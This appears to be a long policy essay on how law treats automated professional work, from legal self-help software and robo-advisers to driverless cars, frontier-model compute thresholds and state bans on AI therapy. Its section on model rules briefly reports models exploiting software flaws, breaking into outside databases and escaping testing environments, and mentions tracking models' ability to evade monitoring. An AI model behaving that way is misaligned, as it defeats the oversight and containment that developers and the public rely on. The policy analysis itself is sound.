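Parsons Technology published Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that turned users' answers into wills, leases and similar documents, with a Harvard law professor appearing on screen to guide them. The Texas committee that enforces the ban on unlicensed legal practice sued. In January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, ruled that selling the program was practicing law and banned the program from the state. Texas had reserved for lawyers any service that requires legal skill or knowledge, such as preparing a will. According to Casebriefs' summary of the ruling, even advising someone whether to file a form required such skill.

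A Texas appeals court had applied the same reasoning to a book in 1992, when it held that a nonlawyer practiced law by writing a self-help manual on wills. Texas treated publishing a legal book or program much like advising each reader in person.

Parsons appealed, but the legislature acted before the appeals court ruled. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) summarizes the debate. Supporters of an exemption pointed out that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials, while complaints against lawyers were common. Opponents worried about "cyber lawyers," videos of lawyers or actors who would ask about a user's problem and give an opinion, and wanted them to meet the same license requirements as live lawyers. They also argued that people harmed by a program, unlike clients harmed by a lawyer,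 could not turn to the courts or the bar for a remedy.

The legislature exempted software products that clearly and conspicuously state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption took effect immediately, and in June the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999).

Under this rule, it no longer matters who prepared the will, and the program's quality doesn't matter either, since a bad program can carry the same label. The lack of complaints was weak evidence of quality, as was the low complaint rate later in Utah's legal services pilot.

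The exemption covers the sale of "computer software, or similar products," including through websites, according to LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition*. The owner of a chatbot that gives opinions on users' legal problems could argue that the exemption covers it, although the opponents in 1999 thought such a program should need a license. But Texas courts kept the power to decide whether services not listed in the statute count as practicing law, so a judge might treat a long conversation about one person's divorce as a service rather than a product.

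### The people behind the program

Jayson Reynoso paid $219 in 2002 for 60 days' use of Ziinet, a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Its owner was not a lawyer, but the site advertised an expert system that "knows the law." Reynoso entered his debts, income and possessions, and the software produced a complete set of forms. It also chose his exemptions, the legal grounds for keeping some property in bankruptcy, and cited a section of California law that he had not entered.

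The forms included a statement, under penalty of perjury, that Reynoso had prepared them himself and that nobody had given him legal advice. When the official handling his case noticed errors and questioned him, Reynoso said he had paid for an "online bankruptcy engine."

The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Reynoso* (2007) that a seller of bankruptcy software had prepared its customer's petition. The court reasoned that customers only supplied data and printed the result, as they would have with a human preparer. It also held that the seller had practiced law without a license, because it advertised legal expertise and its software went beyond typing by choosing customers' exemptions, which takes legal judgment. The court upheld fines, a permanent ban on preparing petitions in Northern California and an order to refund a year's fees to customers there. A lower court had found the service practically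 worthless.

LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, was more careful about advice, and its staff could lose their jobs for giving any. Customers answered a questionnaire that skipped irrelevant questions, such as those about children for customers who had none. The questionnaire offered no personal guidance, though it sometimes showed how most people had answered. An employee checked the answers for spelling and consistency. Software then put them into a template written by lawyers licensed outside Missouri, and an employee tidied the page breaks and mailed the document.

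Todd Janson, who had paid LegalZoom $121.95 for a will, sued the company with other Missouri customers. None of them claimed that a document was flawed. In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri compared the service with a divorce kit that the state's Supreme Court had allowed in the 1970s. Buyers of the kit got blank forms to fill in themselves, with instructions. LegalZoom advertised that once customers had answered a few questions, "LegalZoom takes over." Laughrey concluded that the company was charging for legal work it had no license to do, and she let most of the case go forward. LegalZoom settled before trial. Laughrey's decision was apparently only the second on legal self-help software, after the one in Texas, according to Fortune's *Can Software Practice Law* (2011).

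Laughrey gave two reasons for treating the company as the preparer, with different consequences for AI. The first was that employees reviewed the answers and corrected mistakes. On that reasoning, a company could improve its legal position by dismissing the people who catch errors. The second was that an employee had written the program using Missouri law, since a computer cannot prepare a legal document "without a human programming it." This reason covers a fully automated service but suits a language model less well, because the model learns from large amounts of text and perhaps nobody at the developer ever picked out Missouri's rules on wills. The reasoning in *Reynoso* avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the seller delivered for its fee.

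LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar settled their dispute in 2015 and agreed to support a bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *N.C. Law Regulates LegalZoom, Other Legal Doc Providers*. The resulting statute, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Exemption and additional requirements for website providers* (2016), exempts document websites on much stricter terms than Texas did. A North Carolina lawyer must have reviewed every template, including each part that might appear in a finished document. Customers must be able to see the template or the document before they pay, and the company may not disclaim liability. The company must also register with the bar every year, for a fee of at most $100, and the bar may not refuse the registration.

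These conditions make sense for templates, because someone has already written every sentence a template might produce and a lawyer can read them all. A generative model composes new sentences for each customer, so its owner probably could not meet the requirement without restricting the model to approved text.

### Work that a machine could do

David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, spent fifteen months in North Carolina reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden. He earned $25 an hour and often worked more than 40 hours a week. Federal law requires extra pay for overtime but exempts licensed lawyers who are practicing law. Lola sued for overtime, arguing that he had not been practicing law. He had searched documents for given terms, sorted them into preset categories and blacked out passages according to instructions.

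The trial judge dismissed the suit. The Second Circuit revived it in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (2015), holding that law practice in North Carolina involves "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment." The opinion added that both sides had agreed that someone who performs tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practicing law, a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work*.

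Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018), in *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, called the *Lola* decision a watershed. They argued that as machines improve, fewer tasks will count as the practice of law, and that lawyers' professional rules may no longer cover the tasks that stop counting.

The case is a weak basis for so large a change. The judges relied on a concession by the parties and had to assume that Lola had described his work accurately. No court tested that description, because he and two other reviewers settled for $75,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Skadden, staffing agency OK payment of $75K to doc-review lawyer trio*. Another reviewer lost a similar suit. He had used professional judgment when he tagged certain documents as "key" and commented on whether others might be privileged, according to Law and the Workplace's *Federal Court Says Document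 Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work* (2016).

The sentence about machines, read literally, also conflicts with *Reynoso*, in which software chose the exemptions and the court still called it law practice. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether a task requires legal judgment, whoever or whatever performs it. The difference between this test and the literal reading hardly mattered in 2015, because software that searched for keywords exercised no judgment, but it matters now that language models can draft contracts and analyze disputes. On the literal reading, a state would lose its power to restrict an act as soon as a machine could perform it. In medicine, by the same reasoning, renewing a blood pressure prescription would stop requiring a medical license just when the state had to decide whether to let software do it.

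The FTC avoided the question when it brought a case against DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The agency's September 2024 complaint alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

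The FTC's method resembles certification because it restricts what sellers may claim but lets anyone do the work. The agency didn't have to define the practice of law or determine who had practiced it. An order like this one wouldn't cover a company that makes no such claims, however bad its answers, though state bans would still apply. A 2026 suit against OpenAI directly raises the question of unauthorized practice.

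### Investment advice and trading

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 made it easier to identify who gives automated investment advice, because it covers companies as well as individuals and its definition of an adviser doesn't depend on how they produce the advice. Those who advise others about securities as a business, for pay, generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. When firms began using software to pick investments, they registered as advisers.

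If a 30-year-old answers ten questions on a website and the software puts 80 percent of her savings into a stock fund, the firm has advised her, just as it would have if an employee had chosen the fund. In guidance published in February 2017, the SEC's staff explained that these firms owe clients the same fiduciary duty as other advisers, so they must act with care and in the client's interest. The staff asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires gathered enough information and whether the software would detect contradictory answers. For example, a client who says she can't afford any loss but picks the riskiest portfolio has probably misunderstood something.

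Federal registration involves disclosure and inspections but no test of the advice, so protecting clients depends heavily on enforcing the adviser's duty to them. In 2022 the SEC accused three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab of misleading clients of their automated adviser. The software kept part of each portfolio in cash, from which Schwab earned money, although the firm's own analysis showed that this would leave clients worse off under most market conditions. The subsidiaries paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC applied the rules for advisers to a decision built into the software, without having to prove a fault in the program itself.

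The Investment Advisers Act seems to separate general from personal advice much as the legal cases do. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a newsletter offering the same investment advice to every reader fell outside the Act. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a program that asks about a client's age, income and plans. In 2024 the SEC tightened the conditions under which internet-only firms may register with it instead of with the states. It had proposed special rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest in software that guides investors, but it withdrew them in June 2025, leaving the general duties in place.

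Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, has also required some people who work on trading algorithms to qualify as securities traders. The rule covers anyone primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a strategy that trades stocks automatically, and anyone who supervises that work day-to-day. FINRA calls this registration, but candidates must pass an exam, so it is a license in the strict sense. A junior programmer who writes code to someone else's instructions is exempt. If the firm buys a finished algorithm from outside, the person who monitors it must qualify.

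FINRA wanted at least one person to understand both what an algorithm does and which trading rules it could break. A programmer who has never studied those rules might not know that trading with oneself can create a false impression of demand. The arrangement resembles responsible charge in engineering and is the nearest precedent for Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers. But a trading algorithm has one known purpose, and its designer can study the law that applies to it.

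An exam for designers also does not address failures that begin outside the design. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that server then sent millions of unintended orders. A better-qualified designer might not have prevented this. The SEC relied on a separate rule that requires firms to have controls on the orders they send.

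### Cars without drivers

Driver licensing was designed for human drivers. In 2012 California's legislature defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat as whoever causes the technology to engage. Since 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has offered manufacturers a permit to test on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over. In 2018 it added permits for testing without a driver and for deployment to the public. Companies that want to charge passengers also need a permit from the Public Utilities Commission.

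Each stage produces information for the next, because companies have to report crashes and, during testing, how often the automated system disengaged. The DMV can also take permits away. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. That one decision took the whole driverless fleet off the state's roads, whereas the DMV would have had to suspend human drivers' licenses one at a time.

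Ordinary traffic law took longer to adapt to driverless cars. When police in San Bruno stopped a driverless taxi for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had nobody to ticket. A state law passed in 2024 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance starting in July 2026. The law sets no fine for the notice, but the DMV can consider violations when it makes permit decisions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles responsibility more completely. Before a car may drive itself, the government must authorize it and name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity," that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is engaged, but must be fit to take over if the car signals them to. Journeys with no such person require a separately licensed operator. Regulators can fine the authorized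 company, order it to fix a fault or suspend the authorization, and giving them false safety information can be a crime. The Act also restricts who may market a vehicle as self-driving, so it protects the label as well as reserving the task of driving.

The Act's safety principles must aim for driving at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers achieve. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

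### Who should answer for the program

These rules place responsibility in four different places.

| Approach | Example | Who mainly answers for a mistake | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the tool | Legal software in Texas | Usually the user | A warning label |
| License the firm | Automated investment advice | The firm | Registration and disclosure |
| License the designer | Stock-trading algorithms | The firm, and a named designer or supervisor | An exam for that person |
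| Authorize the system | Self-driving cars in Britain | The authorized company | A government judgment that the system is safe enough |

Exempting the tool is the cheapest approach, and it works best when users can check the result themselves. Someone who buys a form for selling a used car can see whether the price and names are right, but few people can tell whether a bankruptcy program has picked the best exemptions. Licensing the firm gives victims and regulators someone to pursue, but a bad product may reach many customers before they act. Requiring authorization for the system can stop a bad product earlier, if the regulator knows how to measure good performance. Regulators can compare crashes per mile for driving systems, but nobody has an equally simple measure for legal advice.

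In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019), Haupt argues that regulators should start from the law that already governs human advisers. That law protects clients by requiring licenses, imposing duties of care and loyalty, and letting them sue over bad advice. A patient has the same interest in accurate advice whether it comes from a person or from software. Haupt therefore focuses on the relationship in which people use AI, and wants the states to regulate AI advice because they already regulate the professions.

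If a doctor consults an AI system and passes on its advice, the doctor's license and duties still apply. Haupt adds that the doctor must understand the tool well enough to supervise it, which an ordinary medical license doesn't guarantee. Haupt thinks a system that gives advice without supervision should itself need a license before doing so. She thinks professional discipline fits AI least well, because software does not respond to the threat of losing a license.

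California's suspension of Cruise's permit suggests that discipline can still work when a company holds the permit, because the company loses business and can change the software. Lawsuits may be a harder problem. Courts usually judge professionals by what others in the profession do, and Haupt asks what the standard should be when AI becomes better at diagnosis than doctors. If a court applied the human standard, a system's owner might escape liability for a mistake that other systems would easily have avoided.

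Haupt's approach also works only where there is a relationship to regulate, such as a clinic's with its patients or an investment firm's with its clients. The owner of a general-purpose chatbot may insist that it has only users. LegalZoom told its customers that it was not a law firm, and the Missouri plaintiffs admitted that they had never thought they were getting legal advice. Laughrey still let them sue, whereas in Texas a similar disclaimer makes the software lawful.

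## Rules for models and rules for use cases, 2023 to 2026

Courts and regulators dealing with will-writing software, automated investment advice and driverless cars started from an act that the law already restricted. Since 2023, legislators writing laws specifically about AI have mostly started instead from models that took an enormous amount of computation to train, or from systems sold or used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. By December 2026, rules for models applied in Europe and California. Europe had postponed its rules for high-risk uses and Colorado had replaced its law before either took effect.

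### Proposals to license frontier models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compared licenses for deployment and for development. A deployment license would require a developer to get permission before releasing a new model widely. A development license would require permission earlier, and might also require the developer to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before each new training run. The paper argued that a development license might be warranted because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. It suggested licensing only if models came to pose severe enough risks to the public.

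Altman's request fits an old pattern in which people already in an occupation ask the state to license it. OpenAI could have paid for an expensive approval process more easily than most newcomers. Altman did say that smaller companies should be exempt, but mid-sized rivals could still have been at a disadvantage.

Congress did not create the agency. Even so, by August 2026 the federal government was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria," according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). ARI is an advocacy group that wants a federal law, so it has reason to stress the disorder. If its account is right, American developers already face something like a deployment license, but without a published test to prepare for.

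### What the computation thresholds trigger

Legislators chose computation because they could measure it early. For years, developers made models more capable mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling required scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track, and that the results were roughly predictable. A government could therefore identify a powerful model before anyone knew exactly what it could do.

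| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on each new frontier model; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
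| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In Europe, a model that passes the threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

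None of these laws requires a license, because nobody needs permission to train or release a model. SB 53 is closer to registration with compulsory disclosure. A large developer must explain how it handles catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A legislative analysis by the California State Assembly points out that the law sets no standard for that explanation. Breaking the law's transparency, reporting or risk requirements carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

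ARI objects that a developer can comply with such a law while its safety practices are inadequate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, argues for accepting this at first because rules written too early may lock in practices that don't work, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. The law therefore makes companies produce evidence for better rules.

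In November 2026 California published recommendations that the state set AI safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to enact these proposals. If it did, frontier developers would have to meet an outside standard, much as license applicants do.

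The case for regulating models is strongest where harm can happen before anyone sells or uses a product. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The California governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. A rule about hiring or prescribing would not apply to a model that escapes during a test.

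Regulators would also have few companies to watch. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier firms at five to ten. A small office of experts could get to know all of them, but could never inspect every clinic and employer that uses their models.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. This was the strongest challenge so far to the 10^26 threshold. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion.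 SB 53 also counts that stage, so the two numbers are comparable. Another participant pointed out that Kaplan's statement about "most" models would still be true if Anthropic's largest models exceeded the threshold.

SB 53 covers a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold, so one large training run would be enough to keep Anthropic under the law. But a developer must publish a report before release only for frontier models, so the law would not require one for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was. Europe's lower threshold would cover such a model if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

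Kaplan also thinks a developer may eventually be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25, according to the same article.

How long a lower threshold would help depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years, and it will slip below 10^25 when

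t = ln(10) / ln(r)

An older estimate of r, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is about 3, which gives 25 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses newer models and puts r between 16 and 60, which gives seven to ten months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests the true figure is several-fold and perhaps tenfold or more, but calls existing estimates incredibly uncertain. On any of these figures, a legislature that cut the threshold to 10^25 would have to consider cutting it again within about two years.

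Using models is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This exposes a different weakness in thresholds based on training, which leave out the computation a model uses to answer a question. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, many models perform better when they have more of this computation, so a small model with plenty of time can match a much larger one.

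Which operations to count is open to dispute. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to have one model write practice problems and another 6 × 10^25 to train a second model on them. The second model exceeds California's threshold only if the operations used to write the problems count. Developers also restart failed runs and abandon experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if regulators exclude repeated work and discarded branches, developers can hide much of their development process from them.

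A threshold can also cover too much. As chips become cheaper, companies far behind the frontier will be able to afford 10^26 operations. The California legislature tried to avoid this problem in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, by also requiring that training cost at least $100 million. SB 53's $500 million revenue test similarly exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties.

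### Measuring capabilities instead

Computation is a proxy for capability, so a law could instead measure capability directly. AI companies are arguing about how to do this. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

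Kaplan welcomed the idea but showed that loss can rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. In each case the higher scores came from reinforcement learning, which a developer does after pretraining. The index scores are not strictly comparable across companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, but this does not affect the Sonnet comparison.

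Kaplan's other objection, which would apply to many legal limits, is that developers could manipulate the measurement. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost. To make a finished model look less capable, it would have to either sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. Kaplan therefore wants to track finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI research AI systems do, with outside evaluators working inside the companies.

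Ball and Ramakrishnan point out a further problem with laws triggered by a model's capabilities. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer might not know that the law applied until after it had done the risky work. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would also have a reason not to look. Medical boards avoid this incentive by making every applicant take the exam.

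Under California's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model each year and should favor definitions that developers can apply before training starts, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on computation meets all three criteria fairly well, while one based on capability is, at the least, hard to apply before training. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027.

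### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies. Their sample statute covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's later actions don't usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous, but bad management can make a safe bank account risky overnight.

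A rule for companies can address dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as a rival government stealing a developer's training methods or an employee sabotaging its safety systems unnoticed. Regulators would also no longer have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, a problem for anyone who wants to license AI systems. They could require the company to report regularly on everything it was training or using.

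Recent spending figures support this approach. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money went to serving customers and would not count as research. Still, Anthropic would almost certainly be far above a $1 billion research-spending threshold, even in a year when most of its released models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

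Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat such groups as one firm. They concede a more serious objection, that a company spending far less than $1 billion could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon if dangerous capabilities become cheap. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

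### Europe's high-risk list

Use-case rules address harms that occupational licensing mostly does not cover. An employer does not need a license to reject a job applicant, and in most places a bank officer does not need one to refuse a loan. No licensing board can discipline them for a biased decision, though discrimination law may apply. Software can repeat the same bias across thousands of applicants.

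The EU AI Act lists areas in which AI systems count as high-risk, including employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The high-risk category also includes AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. The company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the company must confirm that it meets the requirements, in many cases through its own assessment. Organizations that use the system have lighter duties.

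A system in a listed area is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Software that converts résumés to a standard format would probably be exempt, but software that profiles and ranks applicants would not, because profiling individuals always counts as high-risk. The seller makes this judgment first and must document it.

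General-purpose models fit this scheme poorly. Suppose a shop owner pastes 200 job applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, but the developer sold the chatbot for general use. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the seller's duties. The shop could therefore have to produce technical records on a model it cannot inspect. The developer would normally have to help, unless it had clearly prohibited turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can shift much of the burden to the user, as it can with legal software in Texas.

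These duties were supposed to begin on August 2, 2026, but a week earlier an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, as National Law Review reports, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. A prescription renewal system regulated as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

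The same regulation added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children. Those bans began to apply on December 2, 2026. They needed less preparation, perhaps because they forbid a result rather than regulate a whole field of activity that someone must first learn to manage.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

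Colorado passed the best-known American law of this kind in May 2024. It covered high-risk AI systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and similar matters. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users also had to write impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and spent the next two years asking legislators to change it.

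Colorado legislators first moved the start of the state's AI law from February to June 30, 2026. Then a federal lawsuit challenged the law, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while the state was preparing a replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, so the original law never took effect.

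The main complaint was that the law would burden too many harmless uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the risk with HB 1709, a similar bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered a small employer who posted a job on social media, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the post. An employer who used a chatbot to draft the job description might also have needed a risk management plan. Judges might have rejected this literal reading, but a cautious business would have had to pay a lawyer to advise it on whether it had to comply.

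Colorado's new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the impact assessments but keeps requirements for transparency and documentation, and it gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a suit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

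The new wording is still hard to apply to general-purpose models. If an employer asks a chatbot to summarize 200 applications and then reads only the ten summaries that sound best, the employer made the choice, but the chatbot may well have influenced it. An investigator would have to work out how much weight the employer gave to the summaries, and the employer may not know.

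## Laws and lawsuits that keep reserved acts from AI, 2025 and 2026

While Colorado was cutting back its law on automated decisions, it joined a group of states with much blunter rules on AI in psychotherapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that chatbot use grew rapidly over two years and that people increasingly ask chatbots for mental health advice.

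A state can forbid anyone to offer licensed work through AI, or take the milder step of forbidding false claims that a chatbot holds a license. It may not need a new law, because a prosecutor or private plaintiff can argue that a chatbot's owner has violated existing laws against unauthorized practice. States and companies tried all of these approaches in 2025 and 2026.

### Banning AI therapy

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, is meant to protect people from unqualified therapy providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems." Its main clause, quoted in the blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025), forbids individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

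Illinois defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. This is much broader than the psychotherapy Ontario reserves, which is limited to clients with a serious disorder. A chatbot sold to calm nervous public speakers would fall outside Ontario's definition but might fall within Illinois's. The Illinois law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so the chatbot's maker would probably call it self-help.

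Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. They may also use it to draft treatment plans for their approval and, with the client's written consent, to record sessions. But they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, even under supervision. Unlike ordinary bans on unlicensed practice, the law limits how licensed therapists may use a tool.

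Nevada's law took effect in July 2025. It prohibits offering AI systems designed to provide mental health care or claiming that an AI system can provide it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Public schools may not use AI to do the work of counselors, psychologists or social workers, and violators risk a civil penalty of up to $15,000, according to Gigafact's *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (2025). Licensed providers may use AI only for administrative tasks, according to PolicyRisk.

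The word "designed" makes part of Nevada's ban a use-case-based rule. That part clearly covers an app built to treat depression, but it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if thousands of Nevadans discuss their depression with it, because its developer did not design it for therapy. Illinois's wording depends less on design, but a developer there can still argue that it never offered anyone therapy.

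The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a therapy app, had stopped serving people in Illinois. The company told them that the state's law had banned apps like Ash but not the unregulated chatbots that legislators were worried about. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had a point, because if people who lose a specialized app turn to a general chatbot, they may end up with a product that nobody tested for therapy.

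Professional associations influenced these laws, as they often do in licensing. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers writes in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it recognized the threat early and led the campaign for the state's law. The aims that Illinois officials stated for their law include "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers," according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). Neither statement proves that the danger to patients is small.

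The later laws vary in what they prohibit. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots. Some cover products designed for therapy, and others cover products presented as capable of it. Tennessee's law, for example, forbids developers and deployers to advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, but a company that makes no such claim could offer Tennesseans much the same conversations.

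### California's veto

California's SB 903 proposed a more detailed ban. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said in a California Senate press release that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself."

The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have required a licensed professional to review and approve any therapeutic decision, diagnosis or treatment plan that AI produced. Professionals would also have had to approve AI's detection of emotions and its screening of people who might need therapy. AI would have needed such approval to hold therapeutic conversations with patients, unless the FDA had cleared the product for that use and it complied with federal medical privacy law.

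Under SB 903, software could have given a patient a standard nine-question depression questionnaire, added up the answers and sent the result to a therapist. But without a professional's approval, it could not have told the patient that a score of 17 out of 27 suggests fairly serious depression, or moved the patient up the waiting list.

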